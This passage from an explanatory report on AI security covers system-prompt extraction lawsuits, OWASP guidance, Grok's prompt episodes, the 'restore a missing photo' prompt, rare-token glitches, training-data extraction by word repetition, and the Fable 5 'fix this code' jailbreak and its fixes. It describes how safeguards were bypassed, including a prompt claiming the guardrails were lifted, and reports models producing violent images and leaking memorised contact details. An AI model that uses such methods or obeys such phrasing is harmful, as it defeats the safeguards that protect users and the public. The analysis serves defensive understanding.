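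No court ruled on these questions in OpenEvidence's cases. In October 2025 the company dropped its suit against Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). By then Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing over similar conduct, had acquired Pathway. The dismissal allowed OpenEvidence to raise the allegations again, and it planned to do so in the Doximity case.

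But the law firm Steptoe explains in *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction* that the defendants in that case moved to dismiss, arguing that any member of the public could have asked the chatbot the same thing. OpenEvidence responded with an amended complaint that dropped the trade-secret and copyright claims but kept the breach-of-contract claim, which survived another motion to dismiss. The defendants later admitted causing queries about a system prompt to be submitted.

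A third suit, against Veracity Health, was settled in autumn 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* on 20 October 2026 that OpenEvidence and Doximity had also settled. Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret is therefore still an open question. For now, vendors have better reason to rely on terms of use that forbid extraction than on trade secret law, provided users have agreed to those terms.

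### OWASP's advice

Security engineers tend to care more about what a developer has put in a prompt than about who owns it. The nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of security risks. It ranked "System Prompt Leakage" seventh on its 2025 list for applications built on language models, and advised developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

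In the 2026 edition, this entry was renamed "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved to eighth place, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed first. The ranking depends mainly on a vote among practitioners, so the lower rank doesn't mean leaks have become rarer.

In *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), a security writer on the Taiwanese site iThome explains that the new name covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents that the software retrieves for the model, as well as the system prompt. It also applies when an attacker works out or reconstructs the hidden text without getting an exact copy. The new name fits WhatsApp's notes better than the old one did. It is also a better fit for the internal records that Quarkslab's testers obtained from a support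 assistant without seeing its system prompt.

OWASP tells developers to assume that people will discover hidden context. Developers should therefore keep passwords and other credentials out of it, and shouldn't rely on it alone to control what a user may do. Suppose Acme's prompt contains the password to its stock database and a rule that only managers can approve refunds above £100. Anyone who extracts the prompt gets the password and learns to claim to be a manager, though a customer might guess to do that without a leak.

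Acme can solve both problems outside the prompt. Its software can store the password and query the database itself, so the model never sees the password. The refund program can check whether the logged-in user has a manager's account, regardless of the model's output. A leaked prompt would then reveal only a refund policy that Acme could publish on its website.

Eric ran a small experiment to test whether it matters where a developer puts hidden text. He wrote a fictional policy containing a code and three facts, and placed it in the system prompt, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved note or a tool description. He sent each version to Gemma 4, an open model from Google, with five requests for a harmless summary and five that also asked for the policy.

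The model revealed nothing in the 20 harmless runs. In the other 20, it correctly gave at least two of the three facts 19 times, and the location made almost no difference. The exact code appeared in ten of those 20 replies. In nine of the other ten, the model added formatting marks to the code, so a person could still read the policy but a search for the exact code missed it. A developer who tested only for the exact code would have concluded that half of these attempts had failed. The labels provided no protection here, but the experiment used one model and one invented policy, so the 95% rate is weak evidence about other products.

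### Vendors that publish their prompts

Some vendors now publish some of their prompts. Anthropic began publishing the general instructions for its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025. OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec*, but that is not the text ChatGPT receives. The public code for two programming tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, includes the tools' own prompts but not the instructions for the companies' consumer chatbots.

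Published system prompts can also leave out important parts. Anthropic omitted its tool instructions, so readers of the official page in May 2025 saw only a small part of what the model apparently received. The public copy may be out of date, and the vendor's software may add text about the user or the current task that no general document includes. Extraction is therefore still useful for checking what vendors publish.

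Three episodes involving Grok in 2025 show both the value and the limits of seeing the prompt. In February users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it. He also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts visible. Users who saw only the answers might have noticed that Grok treated the two men gently, but they couldn't have told whether the cause was its training, its search results or its prompt.

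In May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which amounted to admitting that its internal checks had failed twice in three months. It started publishing the prompts on GitHub so that the public could review changes.

In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, readers could see from the prompts published on GitHub that a recent version told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line. But it later mainly blamed older instructions that a software update had brought back into use, including one telling Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. The published prompts had helped readers find a plausible cause, but by xAI's account it wasn't the main one.

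## Cases of strange or disturbing output from harmless wording

When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, readers could look for a cause in its published instructions. But sometimes nothing in the instructions or the user's message seems to call for the chatbot's output. In the best-known recent example, people asked ChatGPT to restore a photograph they had not attached.

### The missing photograph

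In spring 2026 a prompt spread on X that asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo when none was attached. For some users, ChatGPT didn't mention the missing file and made up a picture, often an unsettling one. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (8 June 2026) credits the discovery to an X user, Kris Kashtanova. But Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, writes in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that it examined the viral prompt in early May. Kashtanova may therefore have popularised the prompt rather than discovered it.

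When Android Authority tried the prompt without an attachment, ChatGPT kept replying that there was no image, even when the tester insisted there was one. Given a blank white image to restore, however, it invented strange and sometimes disgusting scenes. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but made up pictures when nothing was attached. Most of these were harmless, but the third, produced from the unmodified prompt, was so extreme that the site decided not to publish it.

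Mindgard then changed a word or two of the prompt, and ChatGPT produced realistic images of sexual abuse, torture and killing, none of which Mindgard had asked for. Mindgard says it told the model that its guardrails had been lifted and it could generate images without restriction. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), however, the prompt led ChatGPT to treat the original picture as extremely graphic. Both accounts may be right, since Mindgard tried several variations, but in either case the wording was no longer harmless.

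The BBC investigated, and the story spread around the world. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which retells the BBC's report, repeats the researchers' warning that people could manipulate ChatGPT into making sexualised and graphically violent images. It names the model as GPT-5.4, which conducts the conversation, but the pictures presumably came from ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image generator OpenAI had introduced in April.

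Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May and apparently had no reply by 22 June, when it published its findings. OpenAI did tell the BBC that it used multiple safeguards. Adepu reports in *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* that the company was investigating and had added safeguards against similar prompts. It was also working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image.

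On 14 July Mindgard wrote that minor variations of the prompt still worked. It concluded that OpenAI had added a fairly simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendencies. This is an outsider's guess, and a more thorough fix could also miss some variants. Having the model ask for the missing image seems a better fix for the original mistake, though it might not help when the user attaches a blank image.

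### Why a missing photo might become a violent one

A chatbot asked to restore a photo should say so if none is attached. Android Authority suspects that the prompt discouraged ChatGPT from doing this by telling it to create an image and ask no questions. This would be a case of competing objectives, because following the instruction would conflict with pointing out the missing photo. The explanation is plausible, but the site didn't test it by removing the ban on questions and counting how often ChatGPT still invented a picture.

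An image generator learns from a huge number of pictures and their descriptions. A request for a red kettle on a white table determines most of the resulting image, but when the user names no subject, much more of the image must come from the training data and whatever the few words suggest. "Restore" may suggest an old, damaged photograph, which might help explain why so many of the pictures looked eerie. This is conjecture, and it is also unclear which component supplied the missing subject. The chat model may have made up a description and sent it to the image generator, or it may have passed on the request without a subject.

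The violence in Mindgard's pictures is easier to explain. The altered prompt strongly hinted at it by saying that the usual restrictions were off, although Mindgard says ChatGPT produced the violence "of its own volition". In ordinary text, such a statement tends to come before something the restrictions would have excluded. In the mixture theory of Wolf and colleagues, it is evidence for the badly behaved part of the model, even if it names no forbidden subject.

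OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) helps explain why a filter on the request might not react. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and left the model's own training in place. Among the cases in which the generator made a forbidden image, the request filter flagged 77.2% in standard mode but only 47.8% in the slower "thinking" mode. A request to restore a photo gives such a filter far less to detect than those prompts did. OpenAI also checks the finished image, but Mindgard's pictures got past that check too, and the missing photo doesn't explain how.

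Malwarebytes quotes Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale, who believes that a dead woman in one of the pictures "is based on someone", or is a composite of real murder victims. Image generators can reproduce parts of their training pictures, but a realistic face is not evidence that this happened. To show that it did, someone would have to find the matching photograph.

### The same prompt on Grok

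Mindgard found on 11 June that the prompt also worked on Grok. It reported this to xAI the next day and got an automated reply. Grok's pictures were sexual or violent too, but looked more like horror films and magazine photography than crime-scene photos. Mindgard takes the contrast as a sign of what each company trained its model on. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, was more cautious in Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), saying only that training material could explain it. The contrast could also arise if one company's filter blocks realistic gore and the other's doesn't.

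When Axios tried the prompt on Grok, the chatbot refused every time. Mindgard had a video of the prompt working the weekend before, and said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. These results are compatible, because a prompt that worked one time in 20 would still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

As with GAO's tests, one picture shows that a safeguard can fail but not how often it does, and Mindgard doesn't report how many attempts produced nothing objectionable. The pictures on X are even less useful for estimating how often this happens, because people share the frightening ones. If a million people tried the prompt and only one picture in 10,000 was disturbing, there would still be 100 disturbing pictures to post. Malwarebytes cites a test that did measure a rate, in which reporters got sexualised images from Grok with 45 of 55 prompts. But those prompts, unlike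 the viral one, were meant to produce such images.

OpenAI also reported that, of 3,112 images it generated from adversarial prompts in standard mode, 27 (0.9%) broke its rules and escaped both the filter on the request and the check on the finished image. At that rate, a person who sent 100 such prompts would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one forbidden image, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI collected these figures before the viral prompt became widely known, and they don't show how often that prompt succeeded.

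### Rare tokens and erratic replies

Researchers had found stranger behaviour in text models three years earlier. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins studied how models in the GPT family represent tokens as lists of numbers. The lists for some tokens were unusually close to the average of all the others. One of these tokens was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username.

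Rumbelow and Watkins asked several GPT-3 models to repeat these tokens, which should be easy for a language model. The models often failed, and instead gave a different word ("distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp"), claimed not to hear the question, or insulted the user. Some replies varied even at a setting that normally makes a model answer the same way each time.

The likely explanation is that the text used to choose the model's tokens differed from the text used to train it. Before training, a vendor compiles the list of tokens from a large sample of text, and any string that occurs often enough can get its own entry. This user posted constantly in a forum whose members count upwards together, so the name became a token. The training text seems to have contained little or nothing from that forum, so the token's numbers stayed close to their random starting values and the model never learned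 how to use them.

By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT had stopped reacting to the tokens, though some older models available to developers still did. OpenAI's next token list removed the cause in this case by splitting the name into several ordinary, well-trained pieces, but the same mismatch can occur whenever a vendor makes a new list. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo developed automatic ways to detect poorly trained tokens and found them in many open models. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2024 that GPT-4o's new list contained long Chinese phrases from spam and pornography sites, which could confuse the model. Vendors can now test for such tokens before release, so a current model that has them has a known and avoidable fault.

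### Repetition and remembered text

Later in 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). ChatGPT repeated the word many times and then switched to unrelated text. Some of that text was copied word for word from its training data, including people's contact details.

Unlike Mindgard, these researchers checked where the output came from. They assembled about nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which are very unlikely to be coincidences. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced training text about 150 times as often as in normal use. An ordinary test would therefore have suggested that it had memorised very little.

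The researchers were less sure why repetition had this effect. They suggested that it might work like the marker that separates documents in training, so that the model stops acting as an assistant and starts a new document. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona et al., 2025) gives a more detailed explanation. Language models give unusually heavy attention to the first token of a text, and a long run of identical tokens disrupts the mechanism that identifies it. Yona and colleagues traced this disruption in open models and could correct it there, but their results don't establish what happened inside ChatGPT.

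Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem at the end of August 2023 and published their findings in November. Within days, users who asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever got a warning that they might be violating its terms. This blocked the known request but didn't remove the memorised text. The researchers had already warned that blocking an exploit doesn't fix the underlying vulnerability. The original result applies only to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it isn't evidence of how much text a 2026 model has memorised or would release.

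### Accident, experiment or jailbreak

In deciding whether something is a jailbreak, it is more useful to ask what the sender wanted, and whether they chose the wording to defeat a safeguard, than to apply the broad definition literally. That definition is based only on the input and what the model does, so it covers the missing photo whenever the result breaks a vendor's rules. But it would be odd to say that someone who forgot to attach a wedding picture had jailbroken ChatGPT.

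| What the sender did | What the sender wanted | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot to attach a photo | The photo, restored | Accident |
| Copied the viral prompt from X | An odd picture | Search for odd behaviour |
| Told the model its restrictions were off, as Mindgard did | To see what the safeguards would let through | Jailbreak |
| Asked GPT-3 to repeat rare tokens | To learn how it would react | Search for odd behaviour |
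| Used a rare token against another player's defence in Tensor Trust | Access to the account | Prompt injection |
| Asked ChatGPT to repeat a word, knowing what would follow | Memorised text | Attack on private data |

An odd reply can become an attack once people know how to cause it. Within months of Rumbelow and Watkins's post, Tensor Trust players were using a rare token in their attacks. The first person to see ChatGPT stop repeating a word had found an anomaly, but anyone who then triggers it 10,000 times to collect phone numbers is attacking the system.

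In the June case, Mindgard's version of the prompt was a jailbreak but the original was not, so headlines that call the case a jailbreak are only partly right. Adepu wrongly describes the more violent images as the product of a prompt with no obvious attempt to get round safety controls. Bing Chat's hostile replies in February 2023 are harder to classify, because some users were provoking the chatbot and others were only having a long conversation.

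The classification affects how a vendor should test. Testers who send only hostile prompts won't find out what happens when a customer forgets an attachment, uploads a blank page or pastes in a stray username. Those mistakes are common, and the people who make them haven't agreed to see strange or disturbing output.

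## The Fable 5 case: a reworded request and a government order

In June 2026 researchers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model by asking it to fix some computer code. The US government responded with an order that led the company to withdraw the model. A vendor can't always tell what the sender of a message wants, and this request might come from a programmer doing routine work or from someone planning a break-in.

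### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, which the company considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that detected and blocked requests related to hacking. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

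By 11 June researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it that day on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

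Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic said the company had no warning before a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to act. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic's chief executive that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

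Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks stalled with the controls still in place. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to prove the problem was already solved. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, so the company made more. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

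The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over military use of its models, and had given more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a claim from anonymous sources that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. If true, this would help explain the hurry, but the government has published no evidence for it.

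### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public description of the wording comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic privately showed her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. In an interview with *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that Fable 5 responded with repairs. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that tested whether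 the repairs worked.

Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Moussouris doesn't mention. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. But "a test script" sounds much more innocent than "an exploit", which helps explain why officials and Moussouris reacted so differently.

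A small example shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose Acme's checkout program accepts an order for minus two kettles and pays the customer for them. A programmer asks a chatbot to fix the program, and it adds a line that rejects negative quantities. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see how to steal from a shop that still runs the old one. To test the repair, the programmer tries to order minus two kettles, which is also what a thief would do.

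A chatbot has to find a security flaw to repair it, so Anthropic can't allow the repair while withholding knowledge of the flaw. Checking requests for the word "security" doesn't help much either. Willison points out that coding models exist partly to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

Whether the request was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant to prevent. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list postdates the dispute, but it gives a way of sorting what Amazon's researchers obtained:

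| Result | Category on Anthropic's list | Should the classifiers block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to known flaws | Benign | No |
| Flaws that other models can also find | Low-risk dual use | Often, as a precaution |
| Code that exploits a flaw | High-risk dual use | Yes |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit. Anthropic describes the whole episode as a borderline case, in which the researchers reached only material that it blocks as a precaution. That description fits the first two rows better than the third. On the exploit, Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

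Moussouris denies that there was any bypass, arguing that defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She is right that the request is legitimate. But Fable 5 first refused to review the code, then provided much of what a review would have contained once the researchers reworded the request. This is a jailbreak in the broad sense, even if everyone who used it was a defender and the result was harmless.

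### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so only those safeguards kept Mythos's abilities from the public. A gap in them could be serious even if the first people to find it got only minor flaws from the model. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could find a jailbreak, foreign adversaries could too.

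Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow rather than universal, meaning that it unlocked only one specific behaviour. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any vendor. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan suggest that officials were requiring perfect resistance. Anthropic's argument is strong against that requirement but weaker as a description of this particular jailbreak.

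"Fix this code" is a narrow request, but a user can attach it to any program, much like a prompt template with a slot for code instead of a question. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes how many targets a technique works on, how much effort it takes and how easy it is to find. This one was easy to find after June because newspapers had described it. But the scale's first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and one that takes them no further gets the lowest rating regardless of the other criteria. So the seriousness of the Amazon jailbreak depends almost entirely on whether it could unlock something that other models couldn't do.

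Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, so the technique wasn't needed to find the flaws in the report. But the researchers had chosen known flaws and planted others themselves, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. A better test would ask Fable 5 to fix code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find and the other models can't. If Fable 5 repaired many of them, the technique would have given the public some of Mythos's special ability. Neither side has published such a test, although the government ran its own tests.

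The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak also needs context. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 in reporting that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours. Within days, the institute extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic counted this as progress towards a universal jailbreak rather than a finished one. Officials could reasonably have found that distinction less reassuring than the company did.

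About 100 security specialists sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took useful tools away from defenders. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order's legal basis was very weak because Lutnick relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

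Other outsiders accepted the government's concern but criticised how it acted. Wong thought it reasonable to clamp down quickly on a technology that could be incredibly dangerous, but found the reasons for the order hazy (*The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, 2026). A White House spokesperson had called the jailbreak "very serious" but given few details to support this. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that limits on exporting AI models might sometimes be justified if the government followed clear and consistent rules. CNAS lists cutting off public access among the possible responses to a serious jailbreak, but wants officials to reproduce the attack and test it on other models first.

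The public evidence supports the critics on the immediate danger. The technique could still have revealed worse flaws, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. But an order that removed the model from every American defender needed a stronger justification than officials gave in public.

### What "over 99%" measures

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI presumably objected to one gap in the old safeguards rather than to the safeguards as a whole.

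The classifier stops 99% of attempts that use one known technique. Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts it made, how much it varied the wording, or whether it used code other than Amazon's. Those details matter because a classifier that stops the original request 99 times in 100 might do much worse when the same task arrives as part of a long debugging session.

We also learn nothing from it about unrelated jailbreaks. The security group 0DIN, in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, counted 11 other working jailbreaks on Fable 5 before the suspension cut its testing short. The new classifier was not a response to those 11. The counts were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors.

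When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's software tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so the new classifier may withhold very little for the examples in Amazon's report. It is useful mainly when a request involves flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, but the published tests didn't cover such flaws.

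### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but hasn't said by how much. Without that number, the 99% figure can't show whether the classifier is any good, since a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%.

Because attacks are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can flag far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose users send a million requests to fix code, and 100 come from attackers using Amazon's technique. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests would stop 99 attacks but interrupt about 10,000 legitimate requests. Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would be an attack.

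Security staff had complained about interruptions before the fix. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident and forensics work to Opus 4.8 in his first tests in June. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. She seems to have been wrong that nobody could block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

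Anthropic later relaxed its safeguards. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But Anthropic still tells people doing routine security work to expect high rates of switching to a weaker model, in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The checks also cover files and search results that the model reads, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious.

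The lower interruption rate doesn't show whether the classifier still stops Amazon's technique as often as it did in July, and outside tests give some reason to check. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), two kinds of automated attack succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. However, the tests covered many subjects besides hacking, and Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1 than to attack Fable 5.

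## How vendors turn reported jailbreaks into fixes

Under heavy government pressure, Anthropic built a new classifier and relaunched Fable 5 about three weeks after Amazon's report on the model. Most reports attract far less attention, but vendors handle them in much the same way. Staff try to reproduce the jailbreak and rate its severity. They may quickly block the known technique while they work on a broader repair to the model or its filters. Testers then attack the repaired system again.

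### What vendors pay for

Vendors also look for jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Anthropic runs classifiers over past conversations to find attempted jailbreaks, and hires outside companies to watch public forums and black markets. It also invites specialists to attack its safeguards before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI tested versions of its recent classifiers.

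Anyone else can try a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. These programmes cover only certain kinds of flaw. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company pays for new universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. OpenAI runs a similar private programme and doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in July 2026.

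OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks. It mainly covers AI agents that an outsider can hijack, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI says that getting a model to be rude, or to repeat something a search engine would find, doesn't qualify. It may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

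| Programme | What earns a reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | A universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak on biological threats | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional, critical security flaw | Nearly $172,000 |

The last figure comes from Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. The bounty for a conventional security flaw can therefore be more than three times the highest bounty for a jailbreak.

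Finding a prompt that gets one bad answer will usually earn a person nothing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions, starting from an empty chat, without setting off the moderation system. OpenAI offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to do this, though it could make smaller awards for partial success.

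Willison objected to this kind of rule in 2025, when Anthropic offered money for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. He thought one that worked on only some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic reasoned that a beginner who wants to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step. If a process has ten steps and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

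That is a good reason to pay most for universal jailbreaks, but it depends on the attacker having only one technique and no knowledge. Somebody who already understands eight of the steps needs help with only two. An attacker can also use a different jailbreak for each step.

Since the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic has opened one broader channel where researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks for that model. But it doesn't consider system prompt leaks from Claude a security problem, and says it doesn't intend to prevent them.

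### Reproducing and rating a report

A language model can answer a message once and refuse it the next time, so when staff try to reproduce a jailbreak, they are measuring how often it works. Anthropic does not reward security reports that are too vague to reproduce. OpenAI requires an attack to succeed at least half the time if it uses planted text to take over another person's agent.

The 50% rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some attacks that matter. If planted text hijacks 30% of the agents that read it, an attacker who puts it on a page that 1,000 agents visit can expect to control about 300 of them.

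The next step is to rate the jailbreak's severity. Security engineers have long rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but there was no comparable system for jailbreaks when officials and Anthropic were arguing about Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to develop it.

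The rater scores a jailbreak on the four criteria from the Fable 5 case: added ability, breadth, effort and ease of discovery. The total determines the level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it when the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

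It makes sense to rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, but the rating can then fall even though nobody has fixed anything. This happens if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, because a jailbreak of the first model then adds less. The rating also depends on the vendor knowing what other models can do.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common framework for grading jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it is modelled on the scoring system for software flaws and grades the abilities a jailbreak unlocks, its scope, and how easy it is to use.

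### The quick block

A vendor that has confirmed a serious jailbreak can suspend the accounts using it and block the exact text. The block soon stops working if users can get the same result by changing a few words. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes a way to use only a few examples to block a whole family of wordings.

Suppose the chatbot must never give football scores, but a user gets last night's score by asking for a fairy tale in which two talking kettles discuss the match. The vendor has a language model write many variations of this prompt, with different characters, matches and kinds of story. The vendor then adds ordinary requests for fairy tales as examples of what to allow, and trains a filter to tell the two sets apart. The filter should then also catch similar requests that nobody has sent yet, such as one for a story in which talking teapots discuss the match.

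In the study's tests, this approach greatly reduced the success of both the attacks the researchers had seen and new ones, but the filter also blocked somewhat more harmless requests. The invented variations were important for catching the new attacks. Anthropic's July classifier for Fable 5 followed the same general idea by targeting the behaviour described in one report.

Rapid response only helps once the vendor knows about a jailbreak. Some Discord users kept their jailbreaks off public forums to avoid detection, so a vendor that monitors only public sites may not learn about them for months. A classifier that searches past conversations may find such jailbreaks sooner, if it can recognise them.

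### Training a model to rank its instructions

Retraining takes longer than adding a filter, but it changes how the model itself responds. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is meant to address the general weakness that a model may obey a user who contradicts the developer.

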